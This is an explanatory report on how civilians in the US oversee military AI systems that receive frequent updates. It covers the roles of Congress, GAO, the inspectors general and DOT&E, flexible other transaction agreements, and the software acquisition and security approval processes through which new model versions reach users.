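# Civilian oversight of military AI that is updated continually under flexible contracts

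## What civilian oversight is and why frequent updates strain it

Civilian oversight of the armed forces is their supervision by people outside the military chain of command: political appointees and civilian offices in the defence ministry, the legislature, public auditors and the courts. In the United States, these overseers developed their methods on equipment that changes slowly. Engineers spend years on an aircraft, testers examine it, a senior official approves it, and squadrons then fly much the same design for decades. But the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) now runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose suppliers and operators can swap the underlying model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new data within weeks. The armed forces may therefore be using a different system by the time an overseer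 finishes reviewing the original. The department often buys these systems under other transaction agreements, which are contracts outside the standard procurement rules.

### The overseers and their powers

The president and the secretary of defense are exceptions to the definition because they command as well as supervise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Position of Secretary of Defense* (2021) lists theirs as the only civilian posts in the military chain of command. The law bars former officers from becoming secretary for at least seven years after they leave active duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), political appointees and civilian employees in the secretary's office help oversee the armed services and the regional commands, and a civilian heads each of the three military departments.

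These officials can halt a programme by order, but they are also pressing for speed. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, quotes the Pentagon AI strategy's slogan "speed wins" and its instruction to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Soldiers may therefore obey their elected leaders faithfully while nobody with an interest in slowing down examines the software.

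The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has more distance from that pressure. Congress created the post in 1983 to supervise operational tests, in which the kind of people who will use a system try it out in realistic conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* provision, the president appoints the director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must tell both houses of Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director's office, DOT&E, approves test plans, observes the tests and analyses the data independently. By law, it sends its reports directly to the secretary and Congress. Its coverage is limited, however, because it oversees only programmes that the director selects for a published list.

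Congress has the widest powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes how members can set the exact purposes of spending, forbid spending on others, reorganise departments, demand regular reports, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Much of this happens on an annual budget cycle. Secrecy rules and claims of executive privilege can keep information from members. For detailed work, Congress relies on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an auditor independent of the executive branch. GAO works mostly on requests or legal mandates from Congress and can sue an agency that withholds records, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.

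Inspectors general are auditors and investigators inside government departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) lists their main tools as direct access to their department's records, subpoenas, and complaints from employees whose identities they must protect. Their jurisdiction can extend to contractors, which matters when a private company makes the model. They report to Congress twice a year, and when they report a particularly serious problem to the agency head, the agency head must forward the report to Congress within seven days.

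Inspectors general cannot correct anything themselves, and the secretary of defense may stop one of their audits on national security grounds. Their independence also depends on presidents respecting it. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, but President Trump removed a number of them in 2025 without notice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

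Courts act only when someone brings a case, but they can be effective when they do. In 2025 the White House budget office stopped publishing legally required data on how it releases money to agencies, and resumed after a court order. Lawsuits over military AI are harder for plaintiffs. Sullivan points to classification, limits on the government's liability, and the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. Judges also tend to defer to the executive's own assessment in such cases.

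### From learning of a change to enforcing a decision

Suppose that a company retrains a tool that suggests targets to military planners. An overseer who wants any say in the matter has to complete five steps:

1. Learn that the change has happened, or is about to.
2. Get access to the new version, to the record of what changed and to any test results.
3. Evaluate the new version, with staff who know both the technology and its military use.
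4. Decide whether the change is acceptable.
5. Enforce the decision, by having the armed forces withdraw, restrict or repair the tool.

Oversight fails if any step fails. An inspector general entitled to every record will not ask for the record of a change that nobody mentioned, and a committee with proof of a fault achieves little without the votes to cut off funding. Small weaknesses also add up. If each step succeeds nine times in ten when the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole process succeeds only about six times in ten.

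Each overseer can do only part of the work. Inspectors general and GAO have good rights of access but no power to enforce. DOT&E can evaluate only the programmes on its list. Congress can enforce through the budget but depends on others to tell it that something has changed. The secretary could decide and enforce within a day but relies on subordinates for everything that precedes the decision. Overseeing an update therefore usually requires one body to pass information to another, and each handover takes time.

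Political science has a standard distinction between two ways that overseers learn of trouble, which comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, looking for violations and hoping to deter others, as in the yearly budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine agency decisions, complain and seek remedies, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz considered fire alarms more efficient, and argued that a legislature that relies on them has not given up its responsibility.

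A 2014 scandal at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows how an alarm can lead Congress to act. CNN, other news outlets and the department's inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on the waiting lists. Members of both parties investigated, and Congress passed a law. The alarm worked because patients and their families knew how long the patients had waited and could tell a journalist.

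Frequent updates weaken patrols because an inspection covers only the version running that day, and its findings lose value with every later change. Alarms work only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to the software and is free to speak. This happens often enough in civilian life. Sullivan observes that a judge notices when a chatbot invents legal citations, and that people sue when a hiring tool discriminates against them. But the survivors of a mistaken air strike have no way of knowing that a program suggested the target, or that someone had updated the program the week before.

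The military's own staff may not know either. Sullivan cites research by military analysts that attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. People already make so many of these errors that a modest rise after an update would be hard to detect. Operators, supplier employees and whistleblowers can still raise an alarm, and they are better placed than outsiders to connect a fault with a change. But they are a much smaller group than the patients of a national hospital system, and secrecy rules bind many of them.

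### What counts as an update

Here, an update is any change to an AI system already in service that can alter its behaviour. A version is the exact combination of model, instructions, filters, data and tools running at a given time, so every update produces a new version. The table lists the main kinds of update. All the examples are illustrative except the last, which describes a real event.

| Kind of update | What changes | Military example |
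|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Code around the model, to close a gap that an attacker could use | A repair to the server software behind an office chatbot |
| New instructions | The standing text that the model receives before each request | An order that a planning assistant always offer a non-violent option |
| New filters | The rules that block certain questions or answers | A looser block on questions about explosives, for bomb-disposal teams |
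| New data source | The information that the system draws on | A feed from a new drone camera into a targeting tool |
| New connected tool | The actions that the system can take | Permission for a supply assistant to place orders as well as draft them |
| Retraining | The model's internal numbers, adjusted on fresh examples | Recognition software that learns to spot vehicles under new camouflage |
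| New base model | The entire underlying model | The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok beside Gemini on a Pentagon portal |

A security patch belongs on the list because it can change a system's behaviour by accident, even when it is meant only to fix a flaw. A new base model is at the other extreme, because it may answer every request differently. Between these extremes, the amount of work an update takes is a poor guide to its effect. One added sentence of instructions can change what a system does more than a long patch, and a connected tool can turn bad advice into a bad action without any change to the model.

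The airframe, engine or explosive charge of an aircraft or missile stays largely the same for years after testers approve it, even though manufacturers make improvements and modern aircraft receive new software. A factory builds many copies of that one design, so a single test campaign can support decisions for a long time. Any flaw in the design also remains, and correcting it may mean recalling hardware from bases around the world.

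Drones are updated much more often. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, wrote on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross in December 2024 that drones reportedly need an update every six to 12 weeks to stay effective. She expected more complex AI systems to need updates more often still, and warned that each substantial update can compromise vital parts of a system. The figure is a rough one for drones in general and does not show how large the updates are. At that pace, a system goes through four to nine versions between annual budget hearings, and two to four between an inspector general's half-yearly reports. An audit finding may therefore concern a version that is no longer in use.

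Not every change moves at this pace. On 9 February, OpenAI promised a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's internal AI portal in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the product arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing. xAI's Grok joined the portal at the same time, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The wait of nearly seven months was much longer than the Pentagon's target of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. But the product was new to the network, and a change to a system already running there can be much faster.

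Overseers also have reasons to want quick updates. A supplier who can replace software in weeks can repair a fault in weeks, and an old version with a known security gap is dangerous to its users. If every change had to wait for an audit, such faults would stay in service longer. Schwarz proposes checking systems continuously and being willing to leave a system unused if nobody has tested it properly. She concedes that this takes time, which commanders in a war rarely have.

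### Office assistants, decision support and autonomous weapons

How much an unexamined update matters depends on what the system does, and the rules differ accordingly. Office assistants are chatbots for writing, summarising and searching. The Pentagon's main example is GenAI.mil, the portal that ChatGPT joined, which had almost 1.7 million users by the summer (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Such a tool mainly needs a security approval to run on the network. Its errors seem mild by military standards, but they can reach Congress. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described officials using the portal to write the reports that Congress uses to supervise them. An update that made the assistant less accurate could put mistakes into those reports before anyone in Congress knew of the change.

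Decision support covers tools that advise a person who then decides, for instance by suggesting targets. Sullivan discusses two Israeli examples, Lavender and Habsora. With these tools, Israeli forces went from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to about 100 a day. Outsiders do not know how accurate the tools are, but Sullivan's argument holds even if every target was lawful. The law of war prohibits strikes whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and this test applies to each strike separately. A tool that finds many more lawful targets can therefore raise the total number of civilian deaths without any unlawful strikes. This means an update that only makes a tool more productive can have grave effects, which a reviewer who checks strikes one at a time will miss.

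Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. They face the strictest rules. The US directive on them requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic testing (quoted in Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025, *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). Top Pentagon officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons. A tool that only suggests targets does not need that approval, because a person still makes the choice. Persi Paoli and Afina argue that oversight should cover the whole life of any military AI system, from first concept to retirement, which would include every update.

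A single model can fall into more than one category, because the categories describe uses. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts for general-purpose AI with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Sullivan notes that by February 2026 the US military had reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, in starting its operations in Iran. A new data feed or connected tool may be enough to move a model from paperwork to operations, and an overseer who tracks only the model's name would not see the change.

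In practice, oversight depends on whether an overseer can know, before an update or soon after it, what changed and whether the change is acceptable. The overseer has to decide before the next update, because after that the decision concerns a version no longer in use. A good record can show what changed, but judging whether the change is acceptable also requires a standard, and that standard depends on how the system is used. An error rate that an office can tolerate in a chatbot drafting memos would be intolerable in a weapon that picks its own targets.

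## How flexible contracts work and which checks they omit

An overseer often depends on a contract to learn what changed in an AI system, because the contract can require the supplier to report updates, keep test results and open its records. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rulebook for US government contracts, supplies default clauses on costs, audits, changes and disputes. An other transaction agreement (OTA) falls outside the FAR, and the parties negotiate its terms. An overseer's rights under an OTA therefore depend largely on what the government's negotiators asked for and the company accepted.

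### From a research exception to a route into production

The name describes what these agreements are not: they are transactions other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. According to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), NASA pioneered them after a 1958 law. The Pentagon's version began in 1989, when Congress let the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which works on breakthrough technologies, use them for research. Congress added prototypes a few years later, extended the authority to the whole department, and in 2015 made the prototype authority permanent. The agreements now come in three types:

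- A research OTA pays for basic, applied or advanced research, usually with civilian as well as military uses.
- A prototype OTA pays a company to develop a technology and try it out.
- A production OTA buys or sustains a successful prototype at scale.

People sometimes call all of these "research contracts", but that is loose usage, because most of the money goes through prototype OTAs. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) put prototypes at $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, or 90%. (GAO left research OTAs out of this count.)

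The legal meaning of "prototype" is also wider than the everyday one. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, it includes a new military application of commercial technology, a business process, and "agile" development, in which programmers build software in short repeated cycles. A chatbot already on sale to the public can therefore count as a prototype when the Pentagon tries it on military work. The department may use a prototype OTA only if at least one of four conditions holds:

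1. At least one nontraditional defence contractor or non-profit research institution takes a significant part in the project.
2. All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
3. Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
4. A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

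A firm of any size counts as "nontraditional" if it has gone at least a year without performing a defence contract subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. Microsoft qualifies, although it was among the ten largest recipients of OTA money in the period GAO examined. About 94% of the money went to agreements recorded as having significant participation by at least one nontraditional firm, but the Pentagon does not know how much of it those firms received.

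In a typical agreement, an office describes a problem, and companies respond with a short paper, a demonstration or a pitch. Officials choose one or more companies and negotiate terms from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Each company builds and tests a prototype, often receiving payment at agreed milestones, and the parties amend the terms as they learn more. If the department chose the company competitively and decides that the prototype has succeeded, it can award that company production work without a new competition, through either a production OTA or a standard contract.

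An early Air Force project shows why this suits software. Staff in air operations centres used to schedule refuelling flights by hand on a whiteboard. Officials awarded a prototype OTA 129 days after receiving the proposal, and it paid for an application that saved about $200,000 of fuel a day, according to the Department of Defense. In 2018 the Air Force used a production OTA to spread the company's development method and software platform to more of its teams, so it had in effect bought a way of producing updates as well as the first application.

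The main safeguard in this sequence is the requirement that the prototype succeed, and the department itself judges whether it has. In the Army's augmented-reality headset programme, Microsoft received a production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion. A 2022 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026). A congressman later revealed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army has since cut back the programme and handed it to Anduril. Frequent updates weaken the safeguard further, because the version that enters production may differ from the one that passed.

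If a prototype is expected to cost more than $100 million, the head of the buying organisation must find in writing that it meets the conditions and that an OTA is essential to its success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must make the finding, and the defence committees of Congress must receive notice at least 30 days in advance. For production awards above $100 million, the committees receive notice only when the department uses the authority.

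### The 2025 orders and the agreements with four AI companies

Officials used to choose between an OTA and a standard contract case by case. On 6 March 2025 the secretary of defense signed a memorandum that made OTAs the default for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's process for buying software in repeated small releases. The memorandum also made "commercial solutions openings", a quick form of competition for commercial products, the default way of inviting offers, according to *DoW Other Transactions* by MITRE, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon. On 9 April an executive order added "a general preference for Other Transactions Authority" across defence procurement (quoted in Kwastel and Murphy, *Expanding Other Transaction Authority*, 2026).

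In July 2025, the Pentagon signed OTAs with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), each had a ceiling of $200 million, and they were meant to speed up the adoption of advanced AI across the department. The companies were to build prototype "agents", AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for what the Pentagon called "a variety of mission areas". The ceilings do not show how much the Pentagon has spent.

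The size of each agreement affected whether Congress had to be notified. An agreement expected to reach its $200 million ceiling would have needed an internal written finding but no advance notice to the defence committees. A single agreement for the full $800 million would have needed both. Signing separate agreements with four competing suppliers is ordinary, but the thresholds apply to each transaction, so a programme can begin without advance notice even when its total cost exceeds the threshold for notice.

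Congress has also made it easier to go from a first purchase to a larger one. Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* reports that the defence policy act for fiscal 2026 lets the Pentagon award follow-on production without competition for all commercial products and services bought through an open call, not just "innovative" ones as before. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) notes that these awards can be OTAs. A company that wins one open competition for an AI service may therefore keep the work for years, and officials lose the chance to ask for better terms in a new competition.

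### An OTA beside a standard contract

The table compares the usual starting positions, based on the Department of Defense guide and what officials told GAO. Individual agreements can differ.

| Term | Standard contract under the FAR | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| Cost data | Large contracts can require certified cost and pricing data, with many exemptions | Officials should exhaust other ways of checking the price before asking for cost data |
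| Audit | Standard clauses make it easier to bring in Pentagon auditors | The parties negotiate access to financial records, within limits set by law |
| Changes | The government can usually order changes to custom work, but commercial purchases generally need both sides' consent | The government can order a change only if the agreement allows it |
| Intellectual property | The government's rights can depend on who paid for the development | The parties negotiate the rights |
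| Disputes | The Contract Disputes Act provides a procedure | The act does not apply, so the parties write their own procedure |
| Termination | The government can end the contract alone, and the company generally cannot | Some agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent |

None of these standard terms was designed for AI. Even with all of them, an overseer would not be notified automatically when a company retrained its model. The terms help indirectly, by creating records and bargaining power that the overseer can use once there is a question about an update.

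A breakdown of labour costs might show that a company spent months on a release it described as minor, or that it spent heavily on training a new version and almost nothing on testing it. Without the breakdown, an overseer has one less way to check the company's description of an update, and taxpayers have less protection against overcharging. One official who had handled a production OTA told GAO that the government would have got a better deal under the FAR, partly because the company would have had to justify its costs in more detail.

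Standard contracts, however, are becoming more like OTAs in requiring less cost data. The fiscal 2026 act exempts nontraditional contractors from providing certified cost data and from following the FAR's cost principles, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. For other companies, it raises the threshold for certified data from $2.5 million to $10 million, as JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* reports. Commercial products were already exempt, and Toh and Ayoub found that the Pentagon had applied that exemption to licences for the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software that helps commanders find and choose targets. Moving an AI purchase from an OTA to a standard contract would therefore often produce no cost data.

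The loss of audit rights is easy to overstate. The Department of Defense guide recommends that fixed-amount agreements generally contain no audit provisions, so officials who later want to see a company's books depend on its goodwill. But the law gives GAO access to records under most of the larger agreements. A financial audit is also a poor way to examine an update, because invoices and timesheets can show that testing took place but not whether the new version misidentifies more vehicles than the old one.

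Officials told GAO that they often buy AI as a service, which the supplier provides continuously, and most of the contracts and agreements that GAO examined in depth took this form. A supplier can replace the model and still deliver the promised service, so the contract file may show no change. This can happen under either kind of contract, but officials may lack a way to respond under an OTA, such as ordering the company to keep the old version running while they test the new one. They have that power only if they negotiated it, preferably along with a method for calculating what the company would be paid.

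Intellectual property terms affect whether anyone outside the company can test an update. An evaluator comparing two versions needs access to both and permission to use the results. Toh and Ayoub object that OTAs give companies more freedom to keep the rights to technology the government paid them to develop. The Pentagon's own guide warns that missing technical data or licences can prevent the government from holding a competition for later maintenance and upgrades. A department that cannot hold a competition has to accept the original supplier's updates or go without them.

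Standard procedures do not remove this risk, because officials still have to ask for the right licence. Federal disaster officials told GAO that they could not share the results of an AI damage-assessment tool with other federal and state agencies because they had not obtained the rights to do so when they awarded the contract. On Project Maven, the image-analysis programme that gave the Maven Smart System its name, officials held a two-day meeting on data rights and still needed more training afterwards.

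The rules on disputes and termination matter when a company resists an overseer's demand. If it refuses to hand over test results, officials working under a standard contract know which procedure to follow. Under an OTA they follow whatever the parties wrote, and if the parties wrote nothing, they first have to agree on a procedure. The version in question could easily be replaced before they do. A company with a right to withdraw can also respond to an unwelcome demand by threatening to leave, and the threat is especially strong if soldiers already rely on its model.

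Some checks apply regardless of the type of agreement. Procurement ethics law covers prototype OTAs. The Pentagon's testing and review policies depend on the acquisition process a programme uses, such as the Software Acquisition Pathway, and according to the Department of Defense guide, an OTA does not exempt a programme from these policies.

### What auditors found in practice

GAO's September 2025 audit is the fullest public account of how the Pentagon uses these agreements. GAO analysed federal contracting data for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, compared the data with the Pentagon's reports to Congress, and examined 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype OTAs. Eight were in Army air and missile defence, four in long-range Army weapons and six in space systems.

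Spending on prototype and production OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Most of that growth came by 2021, when spending reached nearly $17 billion, including $3.4 billion for Covid-19 vaccine development. Spending fell to about $12 billion in 2022 before rising again. The 2025 orders therefore reinforced a practice that was already large.

Ten of the 18 programmes had switched, or planned to switch, to standard contracts after the prototype stage. Two planned to use the shortcut to production without competition, two planned to field their systems through successive prototype OTAs, and four had not chosen a route. Officials who preferred standard contracts for production told GAO that they wanted the built-in protections and a better view of costs, and that their staff knew the FAR well. Some Army officials had wanted to stay with OTAs, but their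 leaders told them that the programmes were too expensive for OTAs.

GAO chose these programmes by hand, so the proportion does not apply to OTAs in general and is probably misleading about AI. Officials said that existing commercial products suit production OTAs better than complex new weapons do, and the Pentagon has used some of its largest production OTAs for software and information technology. Programmes for expensive missiles tend to return to the standard rules before the armed forces buy the missiles in quantity. There is less reason to move a commercial AI model to those rules, although it will probably change more often after purchase than a missile does.

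The audit also found that the Pentagon cannot systematically track prototypes into production. The federal contracting database identifies production OTAs, but it has no reliable way to mark a standard contract that grew out of a prototype. Officials collect that information by hand for an annual report to Congress. For fiscal 2023 they listed 48 such contracts, but only seven were standard production contracts. Most of the others were OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of their data request, which may have caused some of the errors, and they restored the field the following year.

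The database can also omit the actual supplier. About half of the prototype money goes through consortia, groups of companies and universities that a management organisation runs on the government's behalf. In 395 of the 2,431 consortium records that GAO checked, the database listed the management organisation as the supplier instead of the firm doing the work. A member of Congress with questions about an update to an AI tool may therefore be unable to learn from the database who makes the tool. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to track standard production contracts and to report consortium members accurately.

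In April 2026, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal departments and agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the acquisitions were military: an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for an Army combat vehicle, an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure, and Maven.

Maven is the most useful evidence on updates. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the new technology as quickly as possible. Suppliers were supposed to deliver work every week, but officials told GAO that the early contracts were too vague to enforce this. Officials then wrote performance measures into later contracts. GAO does not specify whether the vague contracts were OTAs, so the episode is not evidence against OTAs in particular. But it does show that rapid delivery makes clear terms more valuable, since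 officials need an agreed measure for judging each week's work.

In other cases in the study, companies added AI on their own initiative. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other federal agencies, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot, although no official had specified a need for one. Such additions give buyers new features quickly, but GAO warns that buying software without contract terms on AI raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability.

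### Whether a blank page leads to stronger terms

There are good practical reasons to use OTAs. Firms that normally avoid government work have told GAO that they dislike the slow awards, the demands for intellectual property and the need to build an accounting system solely for the government. An OTA can remove all three obstacles, and officials in several of the weapon programmes said that such firms had supplied expertise they could not easily have found elsewhere. The time saved varies. Space Force officials estimated that an OTA had cut two to three months from a selection process they had expected to take five months. But awards in the sampled programmes took from about one month to 16 months, and the Pentagon's guide lists as a myth the belief that OTAs are always faster.

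Kwastel and Murphy of MITRE want Congress to go further and let the Pentagon buy finished commercial products through OTAs without a prototype. They argue that the prototype requirement makes little sense for technology that already works, and that NASA and several other agencies face no such limit. They also want the Pentagon to withdraw an old regulation that describes prototype OTAs as a tool for weapons. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a dispute over an Army business system, a federal court suggested in a footnote that the award might have failed under this regulation if the losing company had raised it. An OTA for an office chatbot could be challenged on the same grounds.

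Their proposal would make the law match current practice, but would remove a stage at which officials can find out whether a product works for them. Contracting officials raised this concern with GAO about a similar bill and said purchases without a prototype would need careful vetting. The concern is greater for AI than for most commercial goods. Success with civilian customers does not establish that a model can read military reports, and an update made for those customers may suit the armed forces less well than the previous version.

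A stronger defence of OTAs is that the parties can write better terms for AI than the FAR provides. An agreement could require notice before every update, access to the old and new versions, and a right to delay the change. The Department of Defense guide describes ways to enforce such terms. Officials can list a report as a separately paid item and withhold the payment if it does not arrive. They can also require the main contractor to pass obligations down to its suppliers, which matters when one company builds the military system and another makes the model inside it.

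A standard contract can leave officials less room to set terms. Disaster officials who urgently needed an AI planning tool ordered it through an existing contract, then found that its terms did not let them require the supplier to test the tool after the award. If they had negotiated a flexible contract from scratch, they could at least have asked for that testing. But the company can also use such negotiations to ask for limits on how the armed forces use its product.

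There is little evidence so far that negotiators have taken this opportunity. GAO's two studies together covered many agreements and describe no clause that requires a company to announce an update, though finding such clauses was not their aim. Officials who compared OTAs with standard contracts mostly described the protections in OTAs as weaker. GAO's account of the July 2025 agreements gives their form, ceilings and purpose but does not mention updates. The clearest improvement is in Maven's later contracts, which came after years of experience with the earlier ones.

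Strong terms are less likely without experienced negotiators, and one part of the Pentagon told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it had too few. Negotiators also have few examples to copy. Officials at every agency in the 2026 study said that they had worked out for themselves how to buy AI, and that a set of tested clauses would help. Before April 2026, the Pentagon's policies did not require officials to record useful contract clauses, such as a good notice clause, for others to use. That month, it agreed to start collecting lessons from its AI purchases, including such clauses.

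## How an update reaches military users

A contract sets out what a supplier owes the Pentagon, but the department's internal instructions determine how a new version reaches users. If an AI company releases a new model to the public and the armed forces want it in a targeting aid they already use, the company delivers the model, a security official approves it for a military network, and engineers build it into the aid. Testers then try the result, an official releases it to soldiers, and staff monitor how it performs. In practice these steps overlap.

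Civilians take part in several of the steps, but most work for the organisation that wants the update. Few of the rules require notifying anyone outside that organisation when a version changes.

### The Software Acquisition Pathway

The armed forces normally acquire custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, set out in the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). In the first of its two phases, the organisation that needs the software describes its needs in writing and agrees with a programme manager on how users will take part. The manager also draws up strategies for acquisition and testing, and the programme needs a cost estimate. A more senior official, the decision authority, must approve the move to the second phase, in which developers build, test and deliver the software in repeated cycles. They must show that it is fit for operational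 use within a year of the first commitment of money, and deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that. Security fixes can go out between scheduled releases.

The yearly delivery is a minimum, and the instruction encourages more frequent ones. The agreement with the users names the people who decide when a release is ready for operations, and the instruction does not require the decision authority to approve each one. If the software is part of a weapon, the manager must also fit the software's tests and deliveries to the weapon's schedule and assess the safety risks.

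The decision authority is normally the senior acquisition official of an armed service or agency. In the military departments this official is a civilian, but the instruction calls for delegating decisions "to the lowest level practicable". In exceptional cases, the Pentagon's acquisition chief can take over a programme that deserves closer attention, for example because Congress is interested in it. Programmes on the pathway skip the military's joint process for approving requirements. The department does not treat even the most expensive of them as "major defense acquisition programs", a label that brings additional review.

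Programmes send data twice a year to the acquisition chief's office, which is civilian and outside the programmes. Under the Department of Defense instruction, officials may use the data to judge how well the pathway works, but it "will not be used for program oversight".

### Who decides and who finds out

The table follows the targeting aid's new model through the six steps. It shows the usual arrangements under the pathway and the Pentagon's security rules, but individual programmes can differ.

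| Step | Who decides | Record | Does a civilian outside the programme find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The company sets the release date, and the programme office or the Pentagon's AI office arranges delivery | Software inventory and list of components | No routine notice of each version |
| Security approval | An authorising official | Security plan, risk report and signed approval | Security officials do, at least for the first approval |
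| Integration | The programme manager | Product roadmap and list of pending work | Not routinely |
| Testing | The decision authority approves the test strategy | Test plans and results | DOT&E does if the programme is on its list |
| Release | The people named in the agreement with users | The new version and its training materials | Not routinely |
| Monitoring | Programme staff and security teams | Dashboards, alerts and a yearly assessment by users | Security officials see the dashboards, and the acquisition chief's office gets data twice a year |

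Many records exist, but they are spread across several offices, and nobody has to send them to an overseer. A supplier's update will often appear first in the programme's backlog, a ranked list of pending work. The pathway instruction puts supplier updates there alongside software defects and newly discovered threats, so a new base model could be one line among many, with nothing to mark it as more important than the rest.

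The yearly assessment is also of limited use to an overseer. Users judge whether the improvements arrived in time and were worth the money. Their answers can show that a tool is unpopular, but a single judgment may cover a year's releases, and users may be satisfied with a version that makes mistakes they cannot see.

A commercial chatbot can reach military users by a shorter route. The pathway was designed for custom software, but the Pentagon can subscribe to a chatbot as a finished service, so the main hurdle is security approval. ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil shows how hard it is to predict when a product will get that approval. In mid-June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be on the portal within weeks, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. It arrived almost two months late, and Tucker reported that the approval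 covered only unclassified work.

### What the security approval covers

An authorization to operate (ATO) is the security approval a system needs before it runs on a military network. An authorising official reads the security plan and the assessors' findings, and decides whether the remaining risk of a cyberattack is acceptable. Courtney (2026) writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that approval usually takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, gives no source for that figure, but it is consistent with a 2024 report by the trade publication MeriTalk that many defence agencies considered the ATO the longest step in developing and deploying software.

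An update may need more than one approval. In the Army, a system approved for the main office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can run it on devices in the field. Headquarters could therefore be using the targeting aid's new model while a combat unit still has the old one, and an overseer would need to know which version each is using.

A continuous ATO is meant to end the wait for each release. The department approves the organisation that produces the software, including its tools and working methods, and later releases then need no separate approval. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) requires the organisation to show three things: that it monitors security continuously, that it can respond to attacks in close to real time, and that it uses an approved development method with security built in. The application goes through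 these stages:

1. The organisation obtains an ordinary ATO, with no security findings rated "high" or "very high".
2. Assessors examine its software platform, its processes and the skills of its staff.
3. The authorising official and the chief information security officer of the service or agency present the evidence to the department's chief information security officer.
4. If that officer approves, the organisation can release new versions while security staff watch a dashboard and respond to automatic alerts.

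The approval has no expiry date, but the department's chief information security officer can revoke it after a security incident, a poor external assessment or a change in how much risk the department will accept. The organisation can then return to its ordinary ATO. Software built under the approval can also be used outside the organisation's own network. The Navy's software factory, the Forge, builds software for ships that each have their own ATO, and agreements between the Forge and the ships allow the software to be used on board.

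The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* requires a qualified outside team to try to break into the system within 90 days and every year after that. The organisation must also archive component lists for the products it releases, which would help an auditor work out what was running on a given date.

But almost everything in these criteria concerns attackers. Assessors look for vulnerable code, weak access controls and slow responses to intrusions. Even "behavior monitoring" refers to detecting intruders. The criteria do not cover whether a model identifies vehicles correctly or gives sound advice. Developers could replace the targeting aid's model with a less accurate one, pass every security scan and keep their continuous ATO. The programme's tests would determine whether anyone noticed the loss of accuracy.

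The underlying security framework has since changed. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes a replacement that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches its five phases to the steps of the old framework, including authorisation, so the new system keeps the approval step. It extends the logic of the continuous ATO and still addresses cyber risk.

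### Orders to shorten the route

The secretary of defense signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) on 9 January. It directs the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads AI adoption in the Pentagon, to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use "within 30 days of public release". Meeting that deadline is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a company with an excellent model could lose to a competitor that delivers faster. The strategy also orders changes to contract language, including permission for "any lawful use" of a model.

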